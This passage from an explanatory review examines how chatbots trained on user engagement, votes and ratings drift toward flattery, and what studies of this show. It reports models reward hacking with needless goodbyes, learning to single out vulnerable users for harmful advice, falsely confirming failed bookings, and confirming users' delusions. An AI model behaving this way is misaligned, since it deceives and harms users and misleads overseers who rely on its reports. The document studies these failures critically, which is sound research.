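The method assumes that this theory is right, including about the size of the effects. The developer has to know how long compliments keep people talking. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, researchers can't identify a unique set of preferences and beliefs from behaviour without adding restrictions. *MTRec* (2025) tries to estimate users' hidden satisfaction from what they do by assuming that they act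 to maximise it. If Ruth stays for the praise against her better judgement, that assumption is false, and *MTRec* would probably count her extra exchanges as satisfaction.

It helps that some behaviour takes more thought than other behaviour. Agan and colleagues found a bias towards people's own racial or religious group in Facebook's feed, but not in its friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. When quick and careful choices differ like this, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect that the quick ones are misleading.

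A chatbot company could also survey users, as YouTube does, by asking some of them whether a session was worth the time and comparing the answers with its length. In the two-part model, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is valuable but also very moreish. Another warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.

The problem also affects the human judgements that developers use to train preference models. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. An algorithm trained to predict their readings will learn those errors too. A preference model trained on the votes of tired or hurried people could also learn to predict careless votes accurately.

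### Using return visits in place of time spent

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging content by whether people come back later. In their model, each past session adds to the rate at which the user returns, partly through impulse and partly through the value the session gave:

rate of return = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here μ is the base rate, t is the time since a past session, and the sum runs over all past sessions. The parameters α₁ and α₂ measure how strongly a session draws the user back through impulse and through value, respectively, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly those two effects fade.

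The key assumption is that impulse fades faster than value, so β₁ is greater than β₂. Most of the paper's simulations set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. If time is measured in days and a session has the same α for both, impulse at first pulls the user back four times as strongly as value does. After one day, value pulls five times as strongly as impulse, and after two days about a hundred times as strongly. Later returns therefore reveal much more about value than quick returns do.

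Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is possible to distinguish the effects of impulse and value with enough data. In a simulation where impulse conflicted somewhat with the user's interests, choosing items by estimated value gave the user about twice as much value as choosing them by impulse and value combined.

They have tested this only on simulated users, and it needs a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by a single user. A real company would have to pool data from users who seem alike. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which may not hold for a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

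The assumption about fading is the most doubtful part. The method cannot separate the two pulls when they fade at the same speed. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, and it would fail if people can come to seek out a chatbot more while liking it less, as a four-week trial described later suggests. A company also shouldn't simply maximise the number of returns, because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, one way to do that is to make every session so tempting that impulse keeps bringing people back.

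### What people did when offered limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the gap between how much people use social media and how much they would choose in advance to use it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The 1,933 people in the analysis were spending an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

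The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. When the time ran out, the tool blocked the app. Depending on their group, people could get extra time immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits would have cut earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, but participants often gave themselves extra time. They spent about half of the time they saved on other phone apps.

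Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 in payments to keep the tool for three weeks. Their behaviour therefore showed both that they wanted to use the apps and that they wanted help using them less, so a developer who relies on what users do rather than what they say still has to decide which behaviour to follow.

A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. This suggests that using an app now makes people use it more later.

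To estimate the total effect, Allcott and colleagues assume that a person planning ahead values an amount of use x at u(x), but in the moment acts as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes they measured because overuse also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. The 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade.

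The amount of overuse also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefit from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can therefore use something more than they want to and still be better off having it.

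Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, who encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues reply that people kept their limits for 12 weeks, which is hard to explain by politeness, but they expect that offering the tool without this encouragement would have had a smaller effect. The participants had also volunteered, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were on their phones more.

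The 31% figure is for social media and may not hold for chatbots, where addiction "remains underexplored", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). Some chats do seem to make users want to keep talking. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, though this correlation doesn't show that the romance caused the extra length.

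### The two-part user is a modelling choice

The user's impulsive and deliberating parts are assumptions of the model, and nobody has observed them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan acknowledge that there is no standard model of conflicts between them, and that they chose to treat the deliberating part's preferences as the person's actual ones. Allcott and colleagues explain overuse with a single consumer who feels temptation. The experiment with limits therefore supports the claim that people have trouble sticking to their plans, but it can't show that they consist of two parts.

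Which assistant is better for Ruth depends on how the model values impulsive enjoyment. In the version of the example where she stays for the compliments, the model assigns no value to her enjoyment of the last six exchanges. Suppose each of those exchanges is worth x to her. The first four exchanges leave her 6 units ahead and the last six add 6(x − 1), so the flattering assistant beats the candid one once x is more than 4/3. Researchers can't infer x from session lengths, and someone who thinks enjoyment counts even when it is impulsive could reasonably prefer the flattering assistant.

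The deliberating part can also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses sometimes work better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Ruth may have written "be blunt" without knowing how discouraging she would find it, in which case her later choices reflect something she has learned. Developers therefore have a practical reason not to treat every departure from a plan as a mistake. They could still offer limits like those in the experiment, since users can turn them down.

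## What people say they want and what they vote for side by side

Several research teams have asked people what they want from a chatbot and then recorded which replies the same people rate highest. The answers and the ratings match less well than one might expect, partly because of how the researchers ask and what they measure.

### What people ask for in the abstract

In late 2023, researchers asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to imagine giving an AI its core instructions. Participants described in two to five sentences the traits it should have and the behaviour they didn't want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later sorted the answers by the values people mentioned.

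| Trait | People who asked for it | People who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 (49%) | 0 |
| Being helpful, friendly or supportive | 348 (23%) | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 276 (18%) | 0 |
| Honesty | 140 (9%) | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 (9%) | 76 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 (3%) | 15 |
| Trying to influence the user | 12 (1%) | 265 |

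People can ask for truth without asking for bluntness. Many wanted sources, or an AI that says when it doesn't know. A few wanted the truth even if "it hurts", but others asked the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways". One person accepted that an AI has no feelings but still thought "a false compassion would go a long way".

The percentages show what came to mind first. People may leave out anything they take for granted, so the half of the sample who didn't mention truth didn't necessarily care less about it. The sorting also required judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately.

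Larger studies have mostly asked about other things. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* (2026) used an AI interviewer to talk to 80,508 people in 159 countries, but its central question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The answers give a developer little information about tone. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked over 1,000 people how the company's models should behave and found that they largely agreed with its existing rules.

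*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a smaller study of LGBTQ+ people's views on asking chatbots for personal advice, addresses flattery more directly. Some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or "too pro-me", while others valued the validation, often because they had nobody else to give it. At least two did both, which seems similar to Ruth asking for bluntness but rewarding praise. One called chatbots "pandering" and the other compared them to a "yes man", yet both valued them as an affirming place to vent.

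People who discuss ChatGPT's flattery online are similarly split. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9.5% of the discussions it examined. One user had trusted the chatbot's praise of a project and later quit it. But some users liked the flattery, and some people resent candour they didn't ask for. One participant in *Polite But Boring?* found it "strange" that a chatbot questioned a decision not to vote.

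### PRISM, which asked people first and watched them afterwards

The 1,500 answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a larger project that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) designed to compare what people say with how they rate replies. The participants were born in 75 countries and included groups of about 300 each from the UK and the US, chosen to resemble each country's census.

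Participants first used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity were to them. They then held about six conversations each, on anything they liked, on their values, or on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time. Afterwards, participants rated that first answer on the same qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

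People's slider ratings correlated only weakly with what they later said about their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or that none of the replies may have met their standards. The topic matters too, since someone who cares a lot about safety has little reason to think about it when choosing a recipe.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether the sliders predict the ratings. They compared replies to the same opening message so that differences between people and topics couldn't distort the result. The strongest predictor was length, which the survey hadn't mentioned. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, even though the researchers had told the models to stay under about 50 words. Relevance to the question added 3.7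 points, and refusals or phrases like "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.1.

They then asked whether people who put more weight on a quality also rewarded it more. They found almost no link when they measured qualities by counting features of the text, such as numbers and names as a sign of factual content, but a clear one when they used other participants' opinions of each model. People who cared more than average about accuracy gave higher ratings to models that others considered accurate. The link disappeared when each priority was paired with the wrong quality, so it didn't just reflect a liking for good models in general.

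The sliders therefore carry some information, but too little to predict individual choices. A statistical model with no information about the person ranked pairs of replies correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities changed this by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method. Using a better general model added 1.11 points.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback rewarded length less in their other conversations. By the study's estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would no longer reward length at all. If requests about tone work the same way, "no praise" would be better evidence of what Ruth will reward than a slider marked "honesty". This can't be tested with PRISM, because none of its sliders covered warmth, praise or candour.

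### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned for a second study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, even though the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32% over those two years.

The researchers had trained two versions of a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings. One learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also learned each person's own tastes. In a blind test, participants compared these with the ordinary model and with a version that was given a written description of the user. Some descriptions were only demographic, while others also summarised the person's stated wishes and past ratings.

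After one reply from each version, people chose the two trained versions in 31.8% and 28.5% of trials, the ordinary model in 22.0%, and the model given a description of the user in 17.7%. That last model wrote the shortest replies, which explains most of its low share, so the result doesn't show that describing the user to a chatbot makes it worse.

A language model then scored all the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on ratings had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting as if to build a personal bond) by 0.63, and specificity (how concrete and tailored the advice was) by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and an extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher.

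The trained models averaged about 7 points more than the other two. By a rough estimate, the added sycophancy accounts for about 1 of those points (0.50 × 2.25) and the added specificity for about 2 (0.46 × 4.88). People, including many who had asked for truth and stood by that preference, did reward sycophancy, but they seem to have rewarded useful detail more. These are correlations, so something else about the sycophantic replies may have pleased people.

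### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known source of side-by-side votes is Arena, a site that the research group LMSYS started as Chatbot Arena and that was called LMArena for a time. No visitor compares every model, so the site combines votes from many pairings into one ranking.

It does this with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

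chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The site estimates the strength of each model that best fits all the recorded votes, then converts it to a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. The score reflects how often voters pick a model, whatever their reasons.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove the influence of style from this score. Their method, style control, adds terms to the formula for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. With length alone, it becomes

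chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + gz)))

where z is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their total length, and g is how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total means that 40 words against 20 counts for much more (z = 0.33) than 520 against 500 (z = 0.02).

Suppose two models are equally good, but A's replies are always twice as long as B's, and g is 1. A will win about 58% of the votes. The ordinary formula would rank A higher, while style control would attribute the extra wins to length and rank the two models equal.

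When Arena introduced style control in August 2024, small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. But the adjustment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which also makes it better. They had only recorded votes, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

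*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also examined emojis and tone. A language model sorted replies into five groups, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat negative ones, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Most of this advantage may not come from tone, though. When the formula included length, formatting and which model wrote the reply, the coefficient for length (0.238) was about eight times that for a very positive tone (0.029), and emojis had almost no effect. Tone also isn't the same as flattery, since this method would class a false reassurance in sober wording as neutral.

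Even a small bias in votes can matter once a developer trains on them. *From Lists to Emojis* found that examples favouring a particular format were enough to create a significant bias when they made up less than 1% of the training data.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

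According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the version they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled the leaderboard version experimental, but many people had assumed the two were the same model.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's replies were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated the model to raise its scores.

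Arena changed its rules for developers and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experimental version also dropped later that month, when *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adjusted for style and tone.

This case shows that a company can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from chattiness, because nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions. The emojis that drew most of the attention probably mattered least, judging by Arena's own coefficients.

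### How the way of asking changes the answer

A general question and a choice between replies can produce different answers partly because they are about different things. "Is accuracy important?" covers every conversation someone might have, while a vote may be between two pasta recipes that are both accurate. OpenAI has tried a method between these two. It showed people a particular prompt and had them rate criteria for a good reply, from things the chatbot should definitely do to things it should definitely avoid, and let them add their own criteria. This keeps the question specific while preventing pleasant phrasing from deciding the answer.

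People can give different answers to two questions about the same replies. Participants in *PRISM-X* ranked the four models and also rated them from 0 to 100, a few moments apart. The favourite by rating was also the favourite by ranking in only 69% of trials. Ratings agreed with what people said they would pay in 72%. These explicit answers agreed much less often with behaviour, measured by which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to it. That agreement was 30–39%, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models. But participants were told to talk to every model, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they wanted than it would be at home.

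Side-by-side comparison can't be the only reason people favour agreeable chatbots, because the participants who were less satisfied with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant had each used only that assistant.

In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on ratings had a slightly larger lead over the ordinary model after a full conversation than after one reply, so the appeal of a pleasing style did not fade as conversations went on. But these conversations lasted only about five turns, which is too short for anyone to tire of compliments or discover that the advice was bad.

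The tasks people bring matter too. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, perhaps because PRISM's participants talked about values and controversies while Arena's visitors brought more coding and other tasks. The engineer Goedecke argues that style easily impresses people who ask a question just to compare answers, whereas people trying to fix a program choose whatever fixes it. That seems plausible. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena that collects votes during people's ongoing conversations but still adjusts for length and formatting.

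In *PRISM-X*, people found it more acceptable to personalise a chatbot from what users explicitly say or rate (an average score of 74 out of 100) than to infer users' wishes from things like chat history or psychological traits (53).

### Whether voters could check the truth

Someone who says she wants truth but votes for a warmer, less accurate reply may be contradicting herself, or she may have missed the error. Suppose she always rejects a reply she knows is wrong, but spots only one error in five and picks the friendlier reply when she sees no difference in accuracy. She will then vote for a friendly wrong reply over a plain correct one 80% of the time, even though she values truth most.

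There is some evidence that this happens. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented titles by real authors. In two cases, the user chose the reply with the most mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer replies as more factual, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. A person who sincerely wants facts could therefore end up voting for longer replies.

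Asking voters to concentrate on accuracy may not help. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When evaluators scored accuracy separately, language models judged it better, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. The crowdworkers may have been unable to find the errors. If so, a developer needs fact-checkers more than better-designed votes.

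Ignorance doesn't explain every choice users make. One PRISM user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines took the correct replies for propaganda, so that user's idea of truth differed from the fact-checkers'. Most of the 50 conversations were about things like recipes, feelings or politics, where a warmer reply can be just as true. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who chose a flattering assistant tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful, so they may have known what they were choosing.

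None of these studies marked the errors in both replies before people voted. Doing so would directly test whether people who prefer the warmer reply are knowingly giving up some accuracy for warmth or have missed the mistakes, because in the second case the preference would disappear once the errors were marked.

Ruth's ratings are harder to explain as a failure to check. She may not be able to tell whether her opening paragraph deserves a compliment, but she can see that the chatbot complimented it after she wrote "no praise", and she still rates the reply higher.

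## Training and evaluating chatbots on reactions from live users

Reactions from live users cost a company almost nothing to collect, and they come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, not comparing models for a study or a leaderboard. Some companies have therefore begun to train chatbots on these reactions. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a ChatGPT update that it later withdrew. The effect of this training depends a lot on which kind of reaction the company uses.

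### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used users' reactions to choose the chatbot's replies. The chatbot was primitive by today's standards, but the paper is still useful because it compares several signals by whether users came back a month later.

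The company used the reactions to train a second, smaller model to predict how users would react to a reply, rather than to retrain the chatbot. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies, the second model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

The researchers tried three signals that a reply was good: the user kept talking, the user didn't press the button for a different reply, or the user gave it enough stars out of four. They then tested the first two, separately and together, on new users over 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without any scoring.

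| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Asking for a different reply is a small complaint, and avoiding such complaints seems to have mattered more for retention than prolonging the chat. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the last two rows could be chance. The gap between the first two is less likely to be, and it fits the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which a longer session can be a worse one.

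Star ratings were less useful. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the top mark. When the scoring model predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars, conversations grew by 9.8%. When it predicted four stars, they grew by 1.2%, indistinguishable from no change. If nearly everyone gives the top mark, ratings can help a company avoid bad replies, but they contain little information about which good reply is best.

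More data helped a lot. Giving the scoring model ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. Companies with the most users therefore have the most to gain from this method. At best, the paper reports, conversations became 70% longer. (It also has placeholders where a few of its numbers should be, so the finer comparisons deserve some caution.)

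Irvine and colleagues report no harmful behaviour, but they didn't look for any. They assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves. On an app that offers companionship, some of those people may be lonely or unable to stop, and none of the company's measures would distinguish them from users who enjoy the app. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to personality. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

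### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained the chatbot itself on users' reactions. They chose the heart reaction because users who put hearts on a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations don't show that leaving hearts makes users stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

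The researchers trained a model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts when that version went live. The researchers then trained three chatbots, giving the model's predictions a different weight each time, and tested each chatbot on at least a million live messages.

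| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies (approximate) | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. But everyone who used that version got the changed personality, including the great majority who never left a heart.

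The replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. This makes the result easier to interpret than many votes on Arena, where longer replies tend to win. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scale is arbitrary, but Meta trained its helpfulness model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses. If the scores are still on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means the annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, but most users probably wouldn't notice it in a single conversation.

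In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The trained chatbots therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The chatbot trained with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye again and again. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend.

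Chai's main signal, continued conversation, would have had the opposite effect, because a goodbye tends to end the conversation. A chatbot trained on that signal might learn never to say goodbye, even when the user should be asleep. We can't learn much from either habit about how users want conversations to end.

The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe examples out of its training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety score to compensate. They concluded that hearts were probably useful only for improving tone and style.

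That restriction is sensible, but tone and substance are hard to separate when someone asks for an opinion of their work. If Ruth, the job applicant, asks whether her cover letter is good, a more positive tone can easily become a more positive verdict, and a model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones won't detect that shift.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This rule would prevent a warm enough goodbye from making up for not answering the question, which can happen when a developer adds the scores together. It would do less to prevent flattery, because a chatbot can add a compliment to a useful reply without making it less useful.

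The paper doesn't report whether the new versions brought more people back, even though that was a main reason for choosing hearts.

### When only a few users reward harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs ratings could produce something worse than needless goodbyes, which are mostly harmless. Experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they had other language models play the users and give the ratings.

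The researchers began with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. They had it talk to the simulated users, then trained it to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely. They repeated this until approval stopped rising. The important result is what the model learned to do to gain approval. The size of the rise means little, because the researchers had decided what the users would like.

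In one setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. When users asked political questions that revealed their views, it learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

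In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea anyway. This didn't depend on users having bad judgement, since anyone might give a thumbs-up to a booking confirmation before finding out that it was false.

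Not all users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also varied the share who did. The rest gave a thumbs-up to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from details about their background. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In most versions of the experiment, the background described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the researchers left that description out.

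An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that 90% of them give a thumbs-up to a harmful reply and 30% to sound advice. Among everyone else, 10% give a thumbs-up to a harmful reply and 80% to sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets a thumbs-up 79% of the time, while one that always gives harmful replies gets a thumbs-up about 12% of the time. A chatbot that gives harmful replies only to vulnerable users and sound advice to everyone else gets a thumbs-up 80.2% of the time. This is only about one percentage point better than always giving sound advice, but training will favour it if the model can tell the two groups apart.

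Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity can miss this behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no worse on them than before, probably because the test questions didn't contain the details that set off the harmful replies.

Something similar could happen to Ruth even if she isn't especially vulnerable. If many people who sound unsure of themselves write "no praise" but then rate praise highly, a chatbot trained on those ratings could learn to ignore the instruction when a user sounds unsure. It would still be blunt with users who rate bluntness highly, so a test of how well it follows instructions on average might not reveal the problem.

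To reduce harmful replies, Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, as much as 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

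When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who skimmed this reasoning could be reassured by it.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies and the model can identify those users, but not how many real users behave this way. The simulated users may also have been more consistent than real ones, which would make them easier to exploit. The researchers found the same problem in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one model, but these models are also small by current standards.

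### Conversations that could lead users astray

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1,499,397 conversations that real users had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to cause distortion. They defined three types and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

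| Type of potential | What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgement distortion | The chatbot's view of right and wrong replaces the user's | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
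| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies are from Anthropic's summary of the study, which puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code, don't count. If Ruth asked whether to send an application now, that would probably be at most a mild case of action distortion potential. If she couldn't choose a job, answer a friend or plan her day without asking, the case would be severe.

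Two Claude models, rather than researchers, read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus's ratings exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, Haiku wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the published rates may be slightly low. The ratings are accurate enough to show that severe cases are rare, but not to determine the precise rate.

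The rates varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Conversations with severe reality distortion potential were rare, but at the observed rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

In these cases the chatbot most often agreed with what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented falsehoods. In the value-judgement cases it called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in the action cases it wrote complete messages for users to send. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. A developer who only followed users' requests would therefore have allowed much of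 this behavior.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same method to a different set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had given Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three types of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

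This is probably the best evidence so far that real users approve of conversations that might harm them, but the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may also explain part of the result. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and conversations with distortion potential became more common over the same period. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers report that the pattern held across topics, but they don't report a comparison within months.

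They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, which they call actualised distortion. In the December sample, they found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

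Rated conversations with signs that the user regretted an action got fewer thumbs-up than average, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, gave more. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief. A company that relied on ratings to detect harm would therefore miss users who had been misled and didn't realize it.

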